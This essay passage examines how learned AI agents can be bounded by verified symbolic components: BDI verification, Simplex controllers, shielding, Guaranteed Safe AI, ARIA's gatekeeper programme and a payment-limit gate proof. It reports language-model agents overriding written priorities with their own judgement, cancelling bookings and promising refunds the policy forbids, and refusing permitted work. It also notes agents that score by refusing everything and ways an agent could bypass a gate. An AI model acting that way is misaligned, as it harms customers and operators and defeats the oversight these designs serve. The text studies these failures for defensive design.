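Verification can also expose faults in the rules themselves. Fisher and colleagues translated three aviation rules into logic for an unmanned aircraft. One rule requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. Another requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. As the team formalised them, the two rules conflict when an aircraft turning near an aerodrome meets another head-on. A human pilot would presumably turn right without noticing the contradiction, but a programmer has to resolve it before the proof can succeed.

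### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't show that the robot's beliefs are true. If its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, the robot can leave the area without violating the property. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and say the robot "has made the best decisions it can" with the information it had. In their account, the safety of an autonomous system depends on whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs and on how accurate those beliefs are, and they address only its choices.

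How much a proof about the decision-maker leaves out depends on the sensors. If each reading is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 50 readings are all right is only 36%. Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend their method to include such probabilities. Without them, the proof may cover only the most reliable part of the system.

The proofs also don't cover physical outcomes. Fisher and colleagues can prove that once the agent believes the satellite has left its path, it forms an intention to return. Nobody can prove that the satellite will never leave its path, and showing that it will get back requires a separate analysis of the engines and the route calculation.

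The proof may also not cover missing plans. An agent that does nothing never makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, so it would pass many safety checks. To rule that out, the verifiers also need properties about progress, such as "the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position". The checker can try combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, but each input has to be on a list written beforehand. It found the thruster that broke twice because "thruster broken" was on the list. It couldn't have found a problem with a collision, for example, because none of the listed inputs described one.

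### How language models do on decisions with written rules

A written decision-maker is worth these limits only if learned agents make mistakes that it would avoid. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (2026), Michael Winikoff looked for such mistakes. The first test involved a rescue drone with a fixed order of priorities: charge a low battery, support first responders, check on newly detected civilians, support civilians already found, and explore. Winikoff described six situations to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to ChatGPT running GPT 5.2. ChatGPT chose correctly in all six. Claude chose correctly in five, but in the other it stayed with an injured civilian when the rules required it to check on a newly detected one.

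The models did worse when Winikoff reversed the priorities so that exploring came first. Both still recommended delivering food and water to a civilian, apparently because that is what a rescue drone would normally do. People might welcome that judgement in a real emergency, but it's a problem for anyone who needs the drone to follow its instructions.

Winikoff then turned to the airline benchmark and read 50 published conversations in which the customer dealt with Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Seven of them counted as failures:

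- In one, the model cancelled a booking that was more than 24 hours old, because it compared only the dates and ignored the times.
- In another, it changed a basic economy booking for a customer in a very difficult situation, much like Tom.
- In a third, it refused to cancel a business-class booking that the policy allowed it to cancel.
- Twice it handed the customer to a human unnecessarily.
- Once it apparently cancelled three flights when it should have cancelled two.
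- In the last case, the model seems to have followed the policy, and the benchmark's answer looks wrong.

Winikoff concludes that a language model alone isn't enough, because simple code could have prevented several of these errors. That is clearly true of the first two, since a few lines of code can compare two times or look up a ticket class. A written decision-maker would also have got the third right, but a check that only blocks forbidden actions would not, because the model's mistake was failing to act. The other failures are harder to blame on the lack of written rules, since no rule in the policy determines which flights a customer's assistant booked by mistake.

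The model therefore made a booking change it shouldn't have made in three of the 50 conversations. That is 6%, or 60 times the harm rate in the break-even case. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's customers are meant to be difficult and some of them lie or plead. But the sample may also understate the model's harm rate on the full benchmark. The model failed 14% of the conversations Winikoff read, while its overall score of 71% implies a failure rate of 29%. Winikoff left the other 150 conversations for later work.

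Newer models have replaced all of these. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, regularly runs the airline test of Barres and colleagues. In its results of 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 has the top score, 80.0%, which means it fails about one task in five. This score isn't directly comparable with Qwen3's 71%, because OpenRouter uses its own setup, and changing the model that plays the customer can shift the scores.

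Some of those failures probably come from flaws in the test. The grader looks for exact text, so an agent that reports a saving of "$23,552.50" fails if the expected answer is "23553". Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version of the test reports known faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Other flaws raise scores, since an agent can pass many tasks by refusing to do anything. GPT-5.1 also dates from 2025, and models have probably improved at airline bookings since then.

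One of OpenRouter's examples supports Winikoff better than the averages do. GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, looked up a booking that met none of the conditions for cancellation, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another run of the same task, it refused to cancel. A stronger model would make this mistake less often, but the BDI agent's cancellation plans would always prevent it if the booking record was correct.

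### Winikoff's design questions

Winikoff doesn't argue for removing language models from agents altogether, and instead gives developers four questions to ask:

1. Is a language model a good way to solve this problem? Winikoff thinks it's a poor match for safety-critical work and for work where someone must be able to account for each decision. It may suit jobs that need fluent language and can tolerate errors.
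2. Should the model work at run time, or should it write code that runs without it? Code is cheaper to run, and people can inspect it, test it and perhaps verify it.
3. Which parts of the problem could symbolic reasoning handle? The developer needs parts that are precise enough to write down, and enough time, money and expertise to write them.
4. How should the parts fit together? The language model can be in charge and call symbolic modules as tools, the symbolic part can be in charge and call the model, or the two can call each other as equals.

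The second question points to a way to keep a written decision-maker without having people write all of it. Winikoff's rescue drone is a good candidate, because its priorities fit in a paragraph and a model could turn them into a short program. The drone would then apply those priorities in the same order every time, even if the order were strange. This doesn't settle whether anyone should trust rules that a model wrote.

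For the airline desk, Winikoff keeps the language model at run time because customers write in ordinary language. The model would also be in charge, and a symbolic component would check each action against the policy. So even Winikoff, who has worked on BDI agents for decades, wouldn't use one to run this desk.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Tom's request shows why, since no plan in the library fits it. People who defend written agents have several replies.

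The simplest option is to write a fallback plan for when no other plan applies. Fisher and colleagues proved that a satellite with thrusters it can't repair will eventually either believe it is staying on its path or have told ground control about the problem. Similarly, an airline's software agent could transfer every unfamiliar request to staff. This is safe as long as someone is available and the problem can wait. But it leaves staff to do the work that made a learned agent attractive, and if there are many kinds of rare requests, that could be a large share of the total.

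Another reply is that BDI agents already cope with surprises by trying a different plan when one fails. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) give the example of an agent that can get home by train, bicycle or bus. If the train isn't running, it can still try the bicycle or the bus.

This flexibility makes the agent much harder to test. Suppose all three plans are available, the agent may try them in any order, and each step can succeed or fail. If the agent can try only one plan, there are 12 possible paths, of which three succeed and nine fail. If it can try another plan after a failure, there are 165, of which 69 succeed and 96 fail.

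The number of paths grows quickly with the size of the program. Take an agent in which every goal has two plans and every plan has two subgoals, except at the third level, where each plan is a single action. This agent has only 42 plans and 32 actions, but it has 344 paths without second attempts and about 27 billion with them. A machine running 1,000 tests a second would need more than ten months to test all 27 billion.

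Winikoff and Cranefield expected BDI agents to be hard to test, but they were surprised by how large an effect failure handling had. They also found that a BDI program has far more paths than an ordinary procedural program of similar size. Testing every path is demanding, and many developers would settle for making each step succeed once and fail once, which takes at most 18 tests in the going-home example. Winikoff and Cranefield defend the stricter standard because an agent's history matters, so catching the bus is different if the agent has already walked to the station and found no train.

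This is a good argument for proof over testing, since a model checker can merge paths that lead to the same state. But the number of states can also grow too large for the checker, as it did with the three thrusters. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield thought formal methods for agents were "not yet ready for real world application". Learned agents are no easier to test exhaustively, though, and with a BDI agent people can at least count the paths they haven't tested.

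Trying another plan also helps only if a suitable plan exists. Fisher and colleagues said in 2013 that they hadn't looked at planning or learning in detail, and hoped that agents might one day check new plans against important properties before using them. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes extending Gwendolen to make verifiable agents more adaptable.

Since then, language models have become an obvious source of new plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys attempts to put machine learning into BDI agents and similar designs. Of the 62 works that used it for planning, 51 generated plans from scratch. Only three used it to filter out intentions that are unrealistic or conflict with others. None used it to generate the options the agent chooses its intentions from, possibly because learned models are too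 unreliable for that step. Agiollo and Omicini suggest letting a model generate options and having a symbolic check reject the invalid ones.

It is hard to decide what the symbolic part should check. A proof about the old plan library doesn't automatically cover a new plan, because the new plan may interact with the others, as the satellite's repair and movement plans did. Repeating the whole proof for each new plan would be thorough, but the satellite proofs took up to an hour and 19 minutes each, which is too long for Tom to wait in a chat window. Checking each action against the rules just before the agent takes it would be quicker, but then the language model would make the decisions and the written part would only allow or block them. This check would also let through plans that the rules permit but the airline may not want, like Tom's upgrade.

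Putting the symbolic part in charge preserves more of the proof. Agiollo and Omicini describe two recent systems in which a language model translates what a person says into a goal, and a BDI agent then picks a plan using only symbolic methods. Whatever the person says, the agent can do only what its plans allow, though the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the translation. The model also has to express every request in the agent's vocabulary. If that contains only `cancel(R)` and `change(R)`, the fact that Tom is trying to get to a funeral never reaches the decision-maker.

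## The case for a small verified gate on high-stakes actions

People who favour a small gate would write and verify rules only for irreversible or costly actions. The language model would be free to handle everything else, including working out that Tom needs to get to a funeral. They think most of an agent's work needs no written layer. Somebody can later correct a clumsy reply or a wrong flight lookup, but a refund that has left the company's account is hard to get back.

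In practice, it is easier to sort tools than individual actions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of driverless service vehicles. Some of its tools only read sensor data, some only run simulations, and a few send commands to a vehicle. Those commands must be reversible and stay within set limits. The airline agent's tools divide in a similar way, since six of the twelve can't change anything.

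Sorting actions by size is riskier. If a company checks only payments above $500, an agent stuck in a loop could make 100 payments of $499 and spend $49,900 unchecked. Reading can also cause harm, since an agent that can send email could pass on what it has read.

### Why a veto takes less knowledge than a plan

Checking an action is often much easier than choosing a good one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. A short program can reject illegal moves from a beginner or from the strongest chess engine, and its programmer needn't be good at chess.

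The computer scientist Lui Sha gives a fuller example. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a company with two programs for sorting a list. Bubble Sort is slow, but the company has proved it correct. ComplexFastSort is fast, but nobody can verify it. The company can still use the fast one safely:

1. ComplexFastSort may rearrange the items only through a small verified program that can't add, change or delete any of them.
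2. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or ComplexFastSort takes longer than promised, Bubble Sort does the job.

Without the restriction in the first step, ComplexFastSort could pass the check by returning an empty list. Checking a million items takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting them with Bubble Sort may take about 500 billion.

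Sha notes that the result is provably correct no matter what does the fast sorting, even if it's a person. This answers much of the objection from the bitter lesson, because a company can replace ComplexFastSort with something better every year without redoing the proof. It also answers much of the objection about rare requests, because the check is the same for every list.

But the check works so well because "in order" is easy to define and quick to test. Nobody has a one-pass test for whether a reply to a bereaved customer is fair. A veto also can't fix a bad proposal, so an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions gets nothing done. How often this happens to language-model agents has to be measured.

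### Simplex: a simple controller takes over

In a 2001 paper, Sha set out the Simplex architecture for physical systems. Sha accepts that it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, and argues that it is enough to know whether the system would still be in a recoverable state afterwards. In a 2008 dissertation on Simplex, Crenshaw describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

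*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an architecture with three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and needs no verification. A simpler baseline controller can keep the system safe, and a decision module chooses between the two controllers. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

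For example, a car might be heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. Its baseline controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The advanced controller outputs a command to accelerate for one second at 2 metres per second squared. The car would cover 21 metres and reach 22 metres per second, then need another 48.4 metres to stop. The decision module therefore allows the command only if the wall is at least 69.4 metres away. The car accelerates if the wall is 80 metres away, but if it is 65 metres away, the baseline controller brakes and the car stops 25 metres short of the wall.

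The decision module has to check the state the command would produce. At 65 metres the car is still safe, but a module that checked only the current state would let it accelerate past the point where braking could help. The module needs no information about where the car is going or why.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise. The example shows that a manufacturer will pay for such an arrangement in a commercial product. It is weaker evidence about learned agents, because people designed both controllers, and Sha's confidence in the older one seems to rest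 more on its long record than on a proof.

The baseline controller takes the most work, because it is hard to verify for tasks more complex than braking, such as flying an aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers can check the baseline controller while the system runs instead of proving it safe in advance. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

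In the design described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a checker must confirm before every action that the backup could very likely still recover afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over and uses the recovery that the checker confirmed one step earlier. So even the backup can be a learned system, and people have to trust only the checker and its model of how the aircraft moves.

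### Shielding: working out the safe actions in advance

In shielding, a program works out beforehand which actions are safe in each situation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for agents that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

People write two things, a safety rule and a rough model of what the surroundings can do. The program combines them into a game between the agent and its environment. In each round the environment makes a move and the agent answers with an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. To solve the game, the program starts with every state that satisfies the rule. It removes any state from which the environment could push the agent out of the set whatever the agent did, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The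 remaining states are the *winning region*, *W*. The shield then allows these actions:

allowed(*g*, *l*) = {*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}

Here *g* is the current game state, *l* is the latest observation, and δ gives the next state if the agent takes action *a*. The agent can stay safe forever from any state in *W*.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent's job is to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

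The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In the three seconds before the agent could close the valve again, 6 litres might flow in and none out, which would bring 93 litres to 99 but 94 litres to the tank's capacity of 100. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres might drain before the agent could open it again. A simpler rule that only compared the current level with 100 would let the agent open the valve at 98 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the agent could close it.

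A shield can go before the agent, as a list of allowed actions, or after it, as a correction. A shield placed after the agent works even if nobody can retrain the model, and the agent can rank its actions so that the shield picks the first safe one. Language-model agents do something similar when a gate denies a call and the model tries another.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule, always leaves at least one action available, and blocks no more than it must. All three results depend on the model of the surroundings. If a plumber fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, which is outside the model, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The proofs don't cover this case, because the program counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. The shield also has to block an action if any behaviour the model allows could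 lead to a violation, however unlikely, so a cruder model means more blocked actions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

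They grade each part on a scale. The scale for world models runs from 0 (no world model) to 5. The one for specifications runs from 0 to 7, where level 7 would cover everything people might want in any context. The one for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, where level 10 requires a proof that people can read and check.

One proposed example is DNA synthesis. An AI could design sequences freely, but a machine would make only those whose estimated risk stayed below a set bound. This gate covers a single high-stakes action, but its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is a large part of biology. Although the program that checks the finished proof can be a few hundred lines long, the model behind the proof may be enormous, so it is hard to call the whole system a small gate.

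Mistakes in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps is guaranteed to hold in the real world only with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that probability is about 37% after 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the system for short periods and verifying it again before each new one.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. This last reply is less convincing, because it shows only that accurate models can exist inside an AI, and a gate needs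 one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that humans may be too complex for a model that is both readable and accurate. Their solution is to specify a set of things a person might do and require a proof that covers all of them. As with the water tank, a wider set makes the system safer but limits what it can do.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded an attempt to build something like this. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan for a "gatekeeper", AI systems would help people write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs, which a small verified checker would confirm. Systems built this way didn't have to match unrestricted AI. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, developers could agree to use superhuman AI only behind such guarantees if the effort took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential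 value along the way.

The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in a new version of *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million to verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million of it, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems, though earlier projects will run to completion.

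None of the stated reasons is a technical failure of gates. ARIA dropped the assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and a gate can't restrain a model that someone else runs without one. Ammann still lists a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller among the designs the programme might certify. But the cancelled call was meant to show gated AI doing valuable physical work with a numerical safety guarantee, and that evidence is now less likely to arrive before the programme ends in late 2027.

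### A proof for a payment limit

A far more modest guarantee can still be useful. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers up to $5,000 a day. Let *S*ₙ be the total the agent has paid today after *n* proposed payments. The gate allows a new payment of *a* dollars, with *a* > 0, only if *S*ₙ + *a* ≤ 5,000.

The claim is that the total never exceeds $5,000, and the proof is by induction:

1. At the start of the day the agent has paid nothing, so *S*₀ = 0, which is within the limit.
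2. Suppose that *S*ₙ ≤ 5,000, and the agent proposes another payment. If the gate denies it, the total stays the same, so *S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ≤ 5,000. If the gate allows it, *S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ + *a*, and the gate has just checked that this is at most 5,000.
3. The total is therefore within the limit at the start and after every proposal, however many there are.

Suppose the agent has paid $3,200 and proposes a payment of $2,400. That would bring the total to $5,600, over the $5,000 limit, so the gate denies it and the total stays at $3,200. A payment of $1,800 would go through and bring the total to exactly $5,000, after which the gate would deny every further payment until midnight.

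The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds even if the model makes mistakes, a fraudster manipulates it, or the company replaces it with a better one. The proof also needs almost no world model, because the rule covers only what the agent sends out, not what happens afterwards. On the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verification would score 10, since anyone can read the proof, and the specification about 3, the level for limited properties that are fairly easy to write by hand.

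The specification deserves its low score because all $5,000 could go to a fraudster, and another $5,000 could follow just after midnight. The limit doesn't change *p*, the rate of harmful errors in the break-even example, but it caps *L*, the loss from each error. A daily limit below that example's $3,990 threshold would make the learned agent a better choice than the written one, provided that wrong payments were the only danger and legitimate payments fitted under the limit.

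The proof also assumes that the running total is correct. Suppose two copies of the agent propose payments of $1,500 and $1,200 at the same moment, when the total is $3,200. Checked separately, the payments would bring the total to $4,700 and $4,400, so both go through and the real total becomes $5,900. To prevent this, the gate has to check a payment and add it to the total in one indivisible step, before any money moves. If the payment then fails, the total will be too high for a while, and at worst the gate will refuse a payment unnecessarily.

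### When the guarantee holds

The same conditions apply to gates in general:

1. Every consequential action passes through the gate.
2. The facts that the gate uses come from a trusted source.
3. The gate is fail-closed, so errors lead to denial.
4. Whenever the gate denies an action, a safe alternative exists.

A company can easily break the first condition by accident. If the payment agent also has a web browser and the company's card number, it can pay a supplier without calling the payment tool. The risk grows with the agent's freedom. The Browser Use agent that writes a missing upload function could presumably write a payment function too. It is safer to give the bank credentials only to the gate, so that nothing the agent writes can move money by another route. The model can then be left free to do anything else, but only because other systems do not act on its output alone.

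To meet the second condition, the gate should read the company's ledger, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit. A total that the model has calculated or summarised doesn't qualify, because a mistake by the model would become a mistake by the gate. Sha has a similar requirement, called protection, that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part. A trusted bank balance is easy to get, but a trusted distance to a pedestrian is much harder, since that figure may come from a neural network.

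Denial on error is simple for payments. If the ledger doesn't respond, the gate refuses the payment and the supplier waits. For a moving machine, refusing one command isn't enough, because something still has to control it in the next fraction of a second. Sha therefore also requires timeliness, meaning that the simple controller must always run before its deadline.

All four conditions can hold while the rule itself is wrong, as it was when the policy let Tom upgrade his ticket and then change his flight.

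### When doing nothing is harmful

The payment agent can nearly always refuse safely. The day's total rises only when the agent pays, so refusing a payment can't push it over the limit. A supplier may complain about a late payment, and an airline customer may have to wait for staff, but the company can usually repair the damage. In such cases the gate can check one action at a time, without planning ahead as the water-tank shield does.

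In traffic, things can go wrong whether or not the agent acts. A car that brakes hard to avoid a wall may cause a crash if a lorry is ten metres behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe, and they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup would have a shorter specification than the main system, and its proof would need weaker assumptions about the road.

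Such a backup might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop, which requires finding the shoulder, estimating the gaps between other cars and steering. In a tunnel without a shoulder, the backup needs a different plan, or the gate must account for the tunnel before the car enters it.

Even then, the shield may have no action that is certain to be safe. If the model of the surroundings lets other drivers do anything physically possible, one of them can always ram the car, so the winning region is empty. The designers must either assume that other drivers follow some rules or accept a low probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is part of ongoing work on shields that bound such a probability.

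Medicine has both kinds of case. Sha describes a pump that lets patients recovering from surgery press a button for painkillers. The patient is an "impossible to verify component" and might ask for a lethal dose, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A limit like the one on payments works well here, because refusing another dose leaves the patient in pain, which is much better than an overdose.

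Suppose an agent manages treatment for a patient with a fast-moving infection. It orders an antibiotic, and the gate denies the order because the allergy database is down. If an hour's delay is more dangerous than the small chance of an allergy, denial on error is the wrong default. The hospital could write an exception, but someone would have to decide in advance how sick a patient must be for it to apply.

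A specification can hide this problem. A sample formula in Dalrymple's 2024 plan requires roughly that

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

An agent that never treats anyone meets this requirement, because every patient fares as they would have if the agent had done nothing. Comparing outcomes with inaction is reasonable when the agent assists doctors who will treat the patient anyway. If the hospital has replaced those doctors with the agent, the comparison should be with the care they would have given.

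The hospital could add a deadline, such as "within ten minutes, the patient has received the drug or a doctor has taken over". But the gate can't enforce this by itself, because it can only block treatments. Somebody has to be on call, or the system needs a standing order that doctors approved beforehand and a machine or nurse able to carry it out.

Nowaczyk's vehicle agent faces a milder version of the problem. When a vehicle's power system overheats and one of the checks fails, the agent can withhold its command, explain the problem and call a human. That may be too slow if the temperature keeps rising. In the chapter's more active fallback, the agent can run the vehicle at reduced power until someone looks at it.

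The more harm a delay does, the more of the task the hand-written part must be able to perform, and the more the objection about generality applies. The hand-written part needs only one command to handle the overheating vehicle, but for a car in traffic it must be able to do a good share of what a driver does.

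## Does the record of learning beating hand-written knowledge extend to safety limits?

The history behind Sutton's essay is mainly about knowing how to do something well, such as judging a chess position or recognising a word. A gate instead encodes knowledge about which actions people will accept. One way to see whether learning tends to replace that knowledge too is to check which parts of the famous winning systems people still wrote by hand.

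### What learning replaced in chess and Go

The chess program Stockfish, which won a computer world championship in 2016, used a lot of hand-written knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it worked. Stockfish scored each position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as material, king safety and pawn structure, each multiplied by a tuned weight. Other hand-written rules decided which moves to look at first and which to skip. The program also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endgames with few pieces.

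AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, used none of this. Its neural network takes a position *s* and gives two outputs:

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *p* is a probability for each possible move, and *v* is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero uses both to decide which lines of play to search, and it learns by playing against itself. After each game, training shifts *v* towards the actual result and *p* towards the moves that the search preferred. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the other 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

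AlphaZero still relied on chess rules written by people. Ordinary code worked out what position each move would lead to, when a game was over and who had won. It also removed illegal moves. The network gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and the code sets the illegal ones to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 100%. If the network gave 50% to one legal move, 30% to another and 20% to an illegal one, the two legal moves would end up with 62.5% and 37.5%. This works like a shield placed before the agent, in the sense of Alshiekh and colleagues, so AlphaZero, the best-known example of learning beating hand-written knowledge, included something very like a gate.

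DeepMind then removed most of the rules too. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game works. When AlphaZero searched ahead, it used the written rules to work out the next position, list the available moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses its learned model for all three. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go.

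But when MuZero chose a move to play, the game environment still supplied the list of legal ones, so MuZero could consider an illegal move while searching but never play it. The search didn't need the list because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. Illegal moves never occurred in those games because the environment didn't allow them.

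### What this says about limits people want

MuZero is good evidence that a learner can learn a written limit if something enforces that limit through millions of practice games. An agent trained for long enough behind the airline's gate might likewise stop proposing forbidden cancellations, so the gate would rarely have to block one. People who expect models to learn such limits can fairly cite MuZero.

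The fact that MuZero learned the rules of chess isn't evidence that the written rules were unnecessary, because somebody had to put them into the environment before MuZero could learn them. The environment also kept enforcing them, so an occasional mistake by the network did no harm.

The rules of chess are also an unusual kind of limit, since an illegal move doesn't count and so can't help a program win. But the airline's booking system accepts a forbidden cancellation, and the customer may be delighted with it. When a limit expresses what people want, an agent can often do better on its other goals by breaking it.

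Suppose we wanted a chess program that wins without ever sacrificing its queen. A learner rewarded only for the result would sacrifice the queen whenever that helped. The designers could subtract 0.1 from the result for each sacrifice, but the program would still make one that raised the expected result by 0.3. Removing such moves from the program's list of allowed moves would prevent every sacrifice. A person has to write either the penalty or the ban, because the result of a game doesn't show whether anyone cares about the queen. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero had to obey a rule like this, so their success is little evidence of how well learning handles one.

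Rules that express preferences also change more often than the rules of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that AlphaZero trained for chess can't play Go well, even though the same method learns both games. If the airline cuts its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, somebody edits one number in the gate. A language model reads the policy as text, so it should adapt far better than a chess network. But in Winikoff's drone test, both models kept recommending the usual rescue behaviour after the priorities changed.

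### Fields with a clear goal

In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, the AI writer Drew Breunig suggests another reason the history may not carry over. Breunig notes that every field in Sutton's essay has a goal that is easy to measure. A chess game has a clear winner, a transcript can be compared with the words someone spoke, and people can label most objects in a picture. It doesn't matter if a program finds a strange trick for winning at chess, because the rules have no loopholes. But most organisations struggle to define their goals, and when they choose a measure, people game it.

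Breunig was replying to Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work. Mollick had suggested that any organisation that can define quality and provide enough examples might train agents on results alone, without understanding its own processes. Breunig doubts many organisations can define quality well enough.

The airline would certainly find it hard to choose an objective. An agent trained to maximise customer satisfaction would learn to refund everyone, and one trained to maximise revenue would learn to refund no one. A weighted mixture of the two would still leave out things the airline cares about, such as its reputation for treating bereaved customers decently, and the agent would have an incentive to exploit those omissions.

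Hand-written layers have the same difficulty, since an airline that can't define good service can't fully specify it either. But a gate needs much less than a full specification. The airline can be sure it never wants to refund the same ticket twice, even if it doesn't know how to score a day's work at the service desk.

The objection is now somewhat weaker as an argument against learning in general. Agents' results on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, even though freelance design projects have no clean numerical score. But Kapoor and colleagues see a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, as one would expect from Breunig's argument. So vague goals seem to slow learned agents down without stopping them.

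Breunig also disputes the chess story itself. After learned programs overtook Stockfish, its developers trained a small neural network and added it to Stockfish's existing search, and Stockfish became the strongest program again. The network was hundreds of times smaller than the largest one used by Leela, a rival that had learned chess from little more than the rules, and Stockfish can run on a phone. Silver and colleagues had themselves thought that some of Stockfish's techniques could probably improve AlphaZero.

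This correction is fair but small. Learning still took over judging positions, where most of the human chess knowledge was, and what survived was largely search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The correction also concerns how to win, so it doesn't help predict what will happen to safety limits.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is a better test of safety limits than chess because it has no single score, mistakes can kill people, and companies compete for paying passengers. Most of the leading companies now let learned models drive, but they differ in the safeguards they put around them.

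Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as building "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. On that description, Tesla's network has replaced any hand-written planner. A company could still add a check on the network's commands, since "end-to-end" describes how the car chooses its path.

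Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has also moved a long way towards learning. It began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it merged these into fewer, larger models so that the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determines what is relevant. This reasoning resembles Sutton's argument against building human knowledge into AI systems.

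Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the parts fit together:

1. One learned component combines the signals from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers.
2. A second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare and complicated scenes.
3. A third uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.
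4. A separate layer on board checks the proposed paths.

According to the 2026 article, this last layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer non-negotiable. To suit this check, Waymo makes the driving model produce explicit lists of objects and road features as well as the uninterpretable numbers that neural networks normally pass along.

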